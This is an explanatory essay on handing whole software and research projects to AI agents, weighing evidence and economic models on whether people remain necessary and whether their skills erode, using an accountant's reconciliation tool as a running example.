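# Delegating whole software and research projects to AI agents: whether people are still needed, and what happens to their skills

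## What it means to hand a whole project to an agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. It reads files, writes code, runs commands, checks the outcome and tries again, without a person directing each step. The best-known agents for programming are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which both appeared in early 2025. People now also use them to analyse data, run experiments and write reports. Somebody types a request and gets back a finished program or analysis minutes or hours later. Delegation means handing an agent a whole task like this and judging the result, rather than doing the work with the agent's help.

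Delegating a project to an agent raises two questions that people often treat as one: whether the person who made the request still contributes anything, and what happens to that person's abilities when the agent does the work. Researchers asked similar questions about pilots when autopilots arrived, and about factory workers and industrial robots. Unlike an autopilot, which follows a course somebody has set, an agent also works out how to do what the request describes.

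### One project, three ways of working

Suppose a firm's accountant knows exactly how to reconcile accounts but cannot program. Every month she compares the bank statement with the firm's ledger, and the two never quite match. One transfer from a customer may pay four invoices, the bank may charge a fee that nobody entered, or a payment recorded in the ledger on 30 April may leave the bank on 2 May. She wants a program that pairs up the entries that belong together and lists the rest for her to look into.

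A person or an agent has to do each of five jobs here: specify the tool (say what it should do and what counts as done), plan it, execute the plan, verify the result, and answer for it if it goes wrong. Verifying takes two checks, because a program can meet the specification and still not be what the accountant wanted.

With autocomplete and chat, the firm's programmer does most of this. The accountant explains what she needs, and he plans and writes the program while an assistant offers to finish the line he is typing. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) describes these early assistants as making suggestions that the user could accept, modify or reject, so no suggested code enters the program without a person's approval. With a chatbot, he still pastes in an error message, reads the reply and copies the fix into the program himself. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The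 Shift to Agentic AI*, distinguish chatbots, which converse, from agents, which can inspect files, execute commands and change things themselves.

In step-by-step collaboration, the programmer asks an agent for the part that reads the bank's files, looks at the result, asks for the matching rule, objects that it ignores bank fees, and so on until the tool works. The agent types nearly everything, and the specification can start out vague because the programmer corrects it as he goes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction set off around ten actions by the agent. For *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) asked developers what they meant by "collaboration". Most described sorting the work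 into steps for the person, steps for the agent and steps for both, but some described a personal preference with no engineering reason, so two colleagues who both say they collaborate with an agent may be doing very different amounts of the work.

With full delegation, the accountant no longer needs the programmer, though he could delegate too. She writes a page of matching rules, attaches three past months of statements and her own reconciliations, and says the tool is done when it reproduces all three reconciliations. Then she works on something else. The agent picks a programming language, writes the program, tests it on the past statements, fixes what fails, and returns a working tool three hours later.

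People can do the same task with an AI over many rounds or hand it over in one prompt. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares similar requests for blog posts and articles across Anthropic products. The median conversation in the chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

People who delegate to an agent still have work to do. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers direct agents on tasks from their own projects, then had them draw their workflows. The researchers started from a classic description of how people supervise autopilots and robots, in which the supervisor makes a plan and then translates it into commands. The developers mostly skipped the translation because a plan in plain language already served as the command.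 While the agent ran, they watched it or left it alone; one said he might "just watch YouTube". Afterwards they reviewed the result and either told the agent what to correct or fixed it by hand. Some then wrote what they had learned in a file for the agent to read next time.

When the accountant reviews the tool, she might find that it reproduces all three old months but, on April's accounts, lists the payment of 30 April as missing from the bank. She had never written down that a payment may clear in the following month, because every accountant knows it, and none of her sample months ended with such a payment. She adds a sentence, and the agent repairs the tool in minutes. One of the developers in the study by Park and colleagues gave the same reason for most of his corrections: "I didn't communicate something." Anthropic uses nearly the same example to define expertise, with an accountant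 who has never used Python but knows which rules a script must enforce and catches its mistake at month-end.

The agent's tests could not have caught this error because they checked the tool against an incomplete specification. Catching it required knowledge of reconciliation. This does not settle whether a person must have that knowledge, and some organisations already have agents do part of the checking. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, in which 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

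| Job | Autocomplete and chat | Step-by-step collaboration | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifies | Accountant, through the programmer | Accountant and programmer, revising as they go | Accountant, in writing, before work starts |
| Plans | Programmer | Programmer and agent | Mostly the agent, within her limits |
| Executes | Programmer, with suggestions | Agent, in short stretches | Agent, for hours |
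| Verifies | Programmer, line by line | Programmer, after each step | Agent by tests; accountant by using the tool |
| Answers for it | People at the firm | People at the firm | People at the firm |

The last row is the same in every column, and practice so far supports this. Ververs and colleagues studied the writings of four well-known programmers who started using agents in 2025, then surveyed a wider group in 2026. By 2026, agents played a much larger part in the work, but people were still accountable for it. The study is exploratory and isn't meant to represent developers in general.

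### How far delegation had spread by late 2026

Most professional programmers were using agents by the middle of 2026. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 developers worldwide between May and July, reports that 90% used them at work at least weekly and 68% daily. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, puts daily use at only 37% among a different group of respondents in April, up from 14% in 2025. Robbes and colleagues used code, which does not depend on what people remember or admit, to estimate in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) that 22% to 29% of more than 120,000 software projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

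A developer can use an agent without delegating a whole project to it. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers said that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code in full, and about 22% of developers said that agents had written more than 80% of theirs. These figures don't measure delegation, because a programmer who steers an agent step by step would also report that it wrote nearly all of their code.

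The size of the requests is a better guide. In May 2026, more than 70% of Codex users handed over a task that would take a person over an hour, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. These figures measure the work people requested, and agents do not always complete all of it. In the sessions that Anthropic analysed, people still made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it.

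### Three meanings of "necessary"

People who argue about whether humans are still necessary often mean different things by "necessary". They may mean that the work cannot be done properly without a person. They may mean that the agent could manage alone, but a person's involvement improves the result enough to justify their time. Or they may mean that the law, a contract or ordinary morality requires someone to take responsibility for the result, however little they did to produce it.

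A project can stop needing a person in one of these senses and still need one in another. Suppose a better agent allows for month-end payments without being told to, and builds a correct tool from one sentence. The accountant is no longer indispensable, but she may well be worth the cost if spending ten minutes describing the firm's odd customers saves her a day of false alarms every month. If the agent can work out the odd customers from old ledgers, and her checking takes two days a month and finds one £40 error a year, she is no longer worth the cost. The director who signs the annual accounts is still responsible for them, and must answer to the shareholders if the tool hides a theft.

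A person can also be indispensable to a project that isn't worth doing. Suppose a tool cannot work without a clerk's knowledge of why certain transfers never match, and the clerk, the only one who knows, is about to retire. If writing it all down takes three weeks and the tool would save an hour a month, it is more sensible not to have the tool. And somebody who has an agent reconcile a private household budget doesn't have to answer to anyone.

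Each meaning calls for different evidence. Tests of agents working alone show whether a person is indispensable. Finding out whether a person is worth the cost requires comparing an agent alone with an agent plus a person, and counting the person's hours. No test of ability can settle who should be answerable, since that depends on laws and moral views, which people can change. Ability still matters indirectly. For example, a director who signs accounts that nobody at the firm can check takes the blame without having any control over them, so the signature may be worth little.

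### Three kinds of skill loss

"Deskilling" also covers several different problems. A trainee who joins the firm after the tool arrives may miss what researchers call skill formation and never learn to reconcile accounts. The accountant learned to do it over many years, but after two years of letting the tool do it, she may have skill atrophy and be slow and unsure when the tool breaks down. Either problem can affect a whole occupation if enough people in it stop learning or practising.

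The remaining problem is that people may not understand their own finished work. The tool might run to four thousand lines of code that nobody at the firm has read, so nobody can tell an auditor why it paired two particular payments. This can happen to an expert on the first day, with every skill intact. An afternoon reading the code may fix it, whereas atrophy takes practice to reverse and the trainee needs proper training.

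Programmers already report this. In the survey that Kerner describes, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Some developers in the online discussions that Park and colleagues read took steps to guard against it. One gave the agent an outline of the program to fill in, partly to be sure of knowing the design. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) call developers who approve work they can no longer judge "hollow orchestrators". They present this as a danger and do not count how many developers it already describes.

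The same study also provides evidence of gains. In it, 331 developers at Microsoft described what AI let them do that they could not do before, and 36.9% of the answers described work that had been out of reach or impractical. Similarly, the accountant can now produce software. Whether she has gained a skill depends on her unaided performance, meaning how well she does without AI. That may not have changed at all in programming, and it may be falling in reconciliation.

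What people learn may depend a lot on how they use the agent. If the trainee asks for a finished reconciliation and files it, the agent replaces her practice (substitute use). If she does the reconciliation herself and asks the agent to check her answer or explain why two entries don't match, it supports her practice (complement use). She could do both in one afternoon with the same product, so we can't tell much about what someone is learning just from knowing that they use AI.

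### How to read the studies

A randomized trial assigns people by chance to work with or without AI. For example, a researcher might give half of 200 trainees an agent for a month, then test everyone without it. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so a clear difference at the end is probably due to the agent. If the trainees keep the agent during the test, the trial measures uplift (the gain in speed or value that AI brings) and provides little evidence about skill. Trials also tend to be short, and a month is too short to show how ten years of delegation affects an accountant.

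An observational study looks at what people do anyway, so it can cover far more people, doing real work over a longer time, than an experiment can. But people who choose to delegate may differ from those who don't. If a firm's heaviest delegators are its weakest programmers, delegation may have weakened their skills, or weak programmers may have been keener to delegate. Researchers try to reduce this problem by comparing similar cases. Anthropic, for example, compared expert users with novices on the same kind of work, of similar value, in the same month, and says that this only partly removes the problem. Surveys have a further weakness, as Choudhuri and colleagues point out, because people may report that AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

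Studies of learning often give results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, so that results from tests with different scales, such as a programming quiz and a medical exam, can be compared. If trainees average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.3 SD is 3 points, enough to lift a person from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. But the size of a standard deviation depends on who took the test. Among trainees of very similar ability, with a standard deviation of 5, the same 3 points would be 0.6 SD, so an effect may look twice as large only because the group was more uniform.

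## The view that people will soon add nothing

Many people who build AI expect agents to take over whole projects, and some forecasters now expect this to happen in AI research within about a year. Smith reports in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026) that almost everyone he knows in San Francisco's technology industry believes AI's main economic effect is to push people out of their jobs, though most have no concrete argument for this. One concrete argument is that agents are improving at every part of a project, including specifying the work and judging the results. Once they do every part better than people, a person who stays involved will only slow the work down or make it worse.

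### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that AI agents keep improving. They can work for longer without help than they could a year ago, AI has proved famous conjectures in mathematics, and agents get stuck less often on vague requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that Anthropic's Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same kind of training code run faster. In May 2025 the best result was about three times the original speed, and by April 2026 it was about 52 times.

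People who accept all this often reply that somebody still has to say what they want and judge the result. The second premise is that these are tasks too, and agents can learn them. A better agent could have learned the accountant's unwritten rule about month-end payments from the firm's old ledgers. The economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, already trusts AI with a lot of judgement. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he defends his remark that, if he ran the council today, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff economists. As his title makes clear, he doesn't accept the whole view, because a person would still run the council.

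The third premise is that a less able partner does harm. One harm is delay, since work that an agent finishes in three hours may then wait until Monday for approval. The effect on quality depends on when the person overrules the agent. Suppose the accountant and the agent disagree about 100 pairings in a year, and the agent is right about 90 of them. If she always gets her way, the firm ends up with 90 errors instead of 10. But if she overrules the agent only in the 12 cases where she feels sure, and is right in 8 of them, she removes 8 errors and adds 4. The firm then has 6 errors, so she has helped even though the agent is much better than she is overall. The third premise therefore requires both that agents outperform people and that people cannot tell when the agent is wrong.

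### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

The best evidence for the trend comes from AI companies, which use their own agents heavily. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, studied whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before and how much of any speedup is due to AI. It published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

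METR's main public measure is a score that combines many benchmarks and includes results for models that Anthropic never released. METR found that the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the speedup look larger than it was.

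The online commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that one large jump, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the scores quite well. That would still be a considerable speedup.

METR guessed that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train the models. But progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace across the industry had already nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when companies began building models that reason at length before answering. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor at the company, and staff there had no consensus on AI's share.

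In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's share is below 50%. Researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to train the final model, and a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more of it. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If AI makes labour four times as productive and nothing else changes, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its computing power for experiments, progress is four times as fast, but it would be wrong to credit AI with the whole increase.

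Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Better models come from more training compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

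None of these figures shows that people add nothing, because a researcher who does ten days' work in one is still doing research. METR did not compare Anthropic's agents working alone with agents and researchers working together. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR reported that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR there were "signs of life" that this could change soon.

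Outsiders can't check much of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Readers can still debate the benchmark scores, but they have to trust METR on two conclusions that matter more here: that AI caused most of the speedup and that no obvious bottleneck will stop it. METR took no payment from Anthropic and has no evident reason to exaggerate, but its staff disagreed about the unpublished evidence.

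### A forecast of AI research without researchers

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

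METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. The group calculated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, which is roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. METR then projected forward in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027.

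These dates are close together partly because the methods share evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. About three months later, the group moved one member's central estimate for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising forecasts in light of new evidence is sensible, but these have moved by years within a year and could easily do so again.

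Even if the forecast is right, people might still add something. The definition compares AI alone to people without AI, and leaves out teams of both. A company with superhuman AI researchers could still get better research by keeping a few human researchers, if those people could spot some of the AI's mistakes. It's unclear how long this might last, and chess is the obvious place to look for an answer.

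### What happened in chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. The following year Kasparov helped start a form of chess in which each player consults a computer during the game. Three matches between leading players and computers in 2002 and 2003 ended in draws, but programs running on ordinary desktop computers won decisively in 2005 and 2006, the second time against the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Nobody has staged a major match between a person and a computer since.

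People could still help a computer, though. Around 2005 Arno Nickel, a German specialist in slow games played by correspondence, won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer. He used computers himself, and his rating in ordinary chess never reached master level. Eight large "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 allowed any mixture of people and machines. After the first, Kasparov said that a weak player with a machine and a good process had beaten a strong computer alone.

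Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, later measured how well these teams played. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a stronger program from 2013 to judge about 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone from the same years. The mixed teams chose the stronger program's top-rated move more often, and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure. But their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. So the teams were probably better than computers alone or about as good, in years when a computer alone could already beat the world champion.

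It is harder to say when the human partner stopped helping. *AI in Chess* (2026), an online survey, gives only a rough date, about 2014, for the end of the mixed-team era. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which discusses a 2018 collection of games, still says that the computer doesn't do all the work and that people and programs study openings together. ChessBase sells chess software, so it has an interest in saying this, but correspondence players also have days to think about each move, which may give them more chance to contribute. In games at normal speed, the human partner almost certainly no longer helps. *AI in Chess* puts the best program about 820 rating points above the best human, which means the human should expect to score less than one point in a hundred games against it. When a grandmaster and a program disagree, the grandmaster is nearly always wrong and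 has little hope of picking out the exceptions.

On these dates, people stayed useful for between a few years and nearly two decades after computers surpassed them at chess. If AI research follows the same course, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not make human researchers useless that year. The interval could be much shorter this time, since AI is improving faster than chess programs did. It could also be longer, because chess is unusually easy to delegate. The rules state exactly what counts as winning, so nobody has to write a specification, and the result shows whether the program succeeded. A program can also play millions of games against itself and learn from the results. By contrast, whether the accountant's tool should list a £2 bank fee separately depends on what the firm wants, and an AI can't learn that through practice if nobody has written it down.

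Some software work resembles chess in having a clear score. Making code run faster is one example, and the clear score may be part of why AI has improved at it so quickly. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that an earlier speedup in AI progress may have been smaller for work that is harder to check. The evidence that people will soon add nothing is therefore strongest for the projects most like chess. Claude's rising success on vaguely specified tasks suggests that the same may become true of other projects, but a person still had to want something and decide whether they had got it.

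### Comparative advantage

Some economists reply that people will keep working even if AI is better at everything. In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, Hendrickson (2026) uses the example of two farmers. In a day, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up half a banana for each carrot she grows, while Adam gives up only a quarter. Economists therefore say that Adam has a comparative advantage in carrots. If both split their time equally between the two crops, together they grow 9 carrots and 3.5 bananas. If Adam grows only carrots and Betty spends nine tenths of her day on bananas, they get 9 carrots and 4.5 bananas. Both can be better off if they share the extra banana, so Betty has a reason to trade with Adam.

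This explains why a person who is worse at everything can still have work, but not how much the work will pay. Betty gains from trading with Adam because she has only one day to work, whereas a company can run another copy of an agent whenever it can pay for the computing. Suppose an agent reconciles a month's accounts for £5, and an accountant takes a day. Nobody will pay her much more than £5 for that day's work. If agents can do everything else she might do just as cheaply, she still has a comparative advantage in something, but she can't live on what it pays.

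Her wages are safer while computing is scarce. If companies are bidding for every available chip to run agents on drug research, having an agent do the same reconciliation might cost £400, and hiring her would be much cheaper. But if her employer must spend £10 correcting each £5 piece of work, it is cheaper not to hire her, much as chess programs now play better without a human partner.

Comparative advantage also doesn't show that the accountant adds anything to a particular project. Hendrickson is arguing against the claim that everyone will lose their job. She could keep a job, perhaps at a higher salary, by moving to work that agents do less cheaply, such as visiting clients, while agents reconcile the accounts without her. But the gains in the farming example come from Adam giving up growing bananas, and after a few years he may not remember how to grow them. In the same way, comparative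 advantage can protect the accountant's income and still lead her to lose her skill at reconciliation.

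## The view that people remain the limiting factor

Many economists accept that agents will keep improving but expect this to make people's work more valuable. If agents do most of a project quickly and cheaply, its speed and quality depend mainly on the part that people still do. This helps people only while they still have a part to do, and much of the disagreement is about how long they will.

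### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation does little for the whole if the other parts take as long as before. The same is true of projects. Suppose the accountant's reconciliation tool takes 70 hours to write and test, and people spend another 30 working out the matching rules and checking the result. If an agent does the writing and testing ten times as fast, the project takes 7 + 30 = 37 hours instead of 100, so it is only 2.7 times as fast.

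Amdahl's law is the general formula. Let p be the share of the original time that goes on work the agent speeds up, and s the number of times faster it does that work. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the people's part still takes 1 − p, and the agent's part now takes p/s. The overall speedup, S, is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As the agent gets faster, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). Even an agent that wrote the program instantly would make the accountant's project only 3.3 times as fast.

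| Share of the work sped up (p) | Speedup if the agent is 10 times as fast | Speedup if the agent is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 85% | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Each remaining hour of human work is also a larger share of the project than before. If clearer notes about the firm's customers save people 10 hours, they shorten the old project by 10% and the new one by 27%. The slow steps that people still do may partly explain why Anthropic's staff reported a much larger speedup in their own work than METR found in the company's models.

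All of this depends on p staying the same. If agents learn to work out the matching rules from old ledgers, and people's part falls from 30 hours to 5, the ceiling rises from 3.3 to 20. If people's part falls to nothing, there is no ceiling. Amdahl's law doesn't specify how fast p will rise, so someone can accept it and still expect people to add nothing by 2028.

The work left to people can also grow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) found that proposed code changes per developer doubled at one firm, which gives reviewers more to read. If checking the agent's unfamiliar code takes the accountant's firm an extra 20 hours, the project takes 57 hours and the speedup drops from 2.7 to about 1.8.

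Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model how the share of tasks that people do might change over time. In their model, using AI produces data, which improves AI at the tasks it already does and helps it take on new ones. Depending on the conditions, automation either stops partway or eventually covers everything. Even in the second case, the last stretch is slow, because the human share falls as a power law. For example, if the share were proportional to one divided by the number of years, it would be 30% in year 1, 3% in year 10 and 0.3% in year 100. People could then slow down a small and shrinking part of the work for a very long time. They might not earn more for it, since one version of the model combines explosive economic growth with stagnant wages.

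### O-ring automation

Amdahl's law only accounts for time, but a project that is mostly good can still be useless. Imas gives the examples of a drummer who is mostly on the beat and a programmer whose code only partially works in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer set out a theory of this kind of work and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring process, the quality of the whole is found by multiplying together the quality of each task, so one very bad task ruins everything.

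In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add machines to this theory. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend that time on the others and do them better.

Suppose the firm's programmer has ten hours to write and check the tool. The quality of each task is the hours he spends on it divided by ten, and the value of the tool is the two qualities multiplied. His best plan is to spend five hours on each, which gives a value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose an agent can write the tool with a quality of 0.4. That is lower than the 0.5 he reaches in five hours, but he should still use the agent, because he can then spend all ten hours checking, which raises the value to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

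If the agent's quality rises to 0.8, the tool is worth 0.8, and each hour of checking adds 0.08 instead of 0.04, so the programmer's time is worth twice as much. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while automation is partial. They also show that adoption can be sudden even when improvement is gradual. In this example, the programmer ignores the agent until its quality passes 0.25, then gives it all of the writing at once.

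Researchers often estimate how many jobs are at risk by counting the tasks in each job that AI could do. Gans and Goldfarb argue that this overstates the danger when the tasks depend on one another. For example, an agent might do half of a programmer's tasks while the programmer works the same hours and produces more. *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, treats their paper as another reason to think labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse.

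That conclusion holds only if people keep at least one important task. Suppose an agent learns to check programs too, with a quality of 0.9. Agents alone now produce 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and adding the programmer raises this to 0.8. His ten hours used to add 0.8, because without them there was no usable tool, but now they add only 0.08. If the agent's checking becomes as good as his, they add nothing. So the programmer may do better and better for years and then quickly lose most of his value. *Data-Driven Automation* includes a similar long-run case, in which machines take over more and more tasks until they do all the production, even though the tasks complement one another.

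People may also lose tasks that they do better than agents. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats work as a sequence of steps, in which a firm can give several neighbouring steps to AI as one chain. Suppose an agent is good at reading the bank's files and listing the leftover entries, but the programmer is better at the matching in between. If he does the matching, he spends 50 minutes, of which 20 go to the matching, 15 to taking over the agent's work and 15 to handing his own back. If the agent does all three steps, he spends 25 minutes correcting its matching. Letting the agent do everything is quicker, even though comparative advantage would suggest giving him the matching.

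### Whether agents take the expert tasks

Even where people are still needed, automation may change who does the work and what they earn. Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* that the effect on workers depends on which tasks automation removes. If it removes the tasks that take the most training, more people can do the remaining job, so employment rises and wages fall. If it removes the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder on average, so fewer people qualify, wages rise and employment falls.

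Their main example, which includes bank reconciliation, compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States. Computers took over routine work from both. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, which takes specialised knowledge, while inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and mostly kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | Hourly pay in 2018, adjusted for inflation |
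|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had gone, and estimated the expertise each task required from how many uncommon, specialised words described it. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because fewer, faster clerks could meet the demand for bookkeeping. The data end before agents existed, so they show what happened when computers took over routine tasks, and agents may take over a different mix of tasks.

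The same tool can help one worker and hurt another. A tool that matches accounting entries takes over the dull part of an accountant's job, leaving work that requires more expertise on average, such as judging whether a customer's odd payments are a mistake or a fraud. A junior clerk may lose the hardest part of the job to the same tool and be left filing its output, which almost anyone can do.

In Autor and Thompson's model, once a machine does a task, nobody needs the expertise for it. This describes pocket calculators well. But if a firm has to check an AI agent's reconciliations, someone there still needs to know how to reconcile accounts.

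### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking agents' work will become the main limit on what economies can get from AI. In their model, more computing and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of having an agent do a task. The cost of checking the result falls much less, because it depends on how much time people have and how fast they can understand things. Agents can therefore do a growing amount of work that costs too much to check.

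Suppose an agent builds a reconciliation tool for £5, and the accountant spends a day, at £200, checking it. If the agent's price falls to 5p, the total cost of a checked tool falls only from £205 to £200.05. This is Amdahl's law with money in place of time. Catalini and colleagues think it also explains which AI products caught on first, since people can check a chat reply, an image or a few lines of code in seconds.

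The firm could also save the £200 by not checking. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to do this, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the harm from mistakes. For instance, if the tool misses payments, customers may get demands for bills they have already paid. Measured output would look high, but some of the work would only appear to meet its purpose.

Catalini and colleagues expect agents to take over much of people's judgement as well, so their argument, unlike that of many economists, does not rely on people having better judgement than AI. They recommend that people state what they want, let machines do the work, then verify the result and take responsibility for it. They seem to have written their own paper this way. In their acknowledgements, they thank ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for execution and write "we provided intent and verification".

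Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI for verification, as many organisations already do, creates false confidence because AI systems tend to have the same blind spots. Celik and Bashir M. (2026) likewise argue in *The Socratic PAUSE* that agreement among AI models is not independent verification in science.

How much this matters depends on how many mistakes the models share. Suppose one agent makes 100 mistakes in a year's reconciliations, and a second agent catches 90% of the mistakes it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 10 remain. But suppose 40 of the mistakes come from payments that clear the following month, and neither agent knows this can happen. The second agent approves all 40 and catches 54 of the other 60, so 46 remain, though the firm may think only 10 do.

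This is a good reason not to count two agreeing agents as two independent opinions, but it doesn't show that a person has to do the checking. The accountant has blind spots too, and after reading reconciliations all day she may miss mistakes that an agent would catch. The firm could have her check only the unusual payments. Some checks don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as comparing the tool's total with the actual bank balance. Catalini and colleagues build the limit into their model by tying the cost of verification to human time, so the model can't be used to predict how far AI will lower that cost. If agents become reliable checkers, verification will stop being scarce, just as writing code did.

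### The backlog of untested hypotheses

Scientists already face a similar problem, because AI can suggest ideas much faster than laboratories can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% also said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

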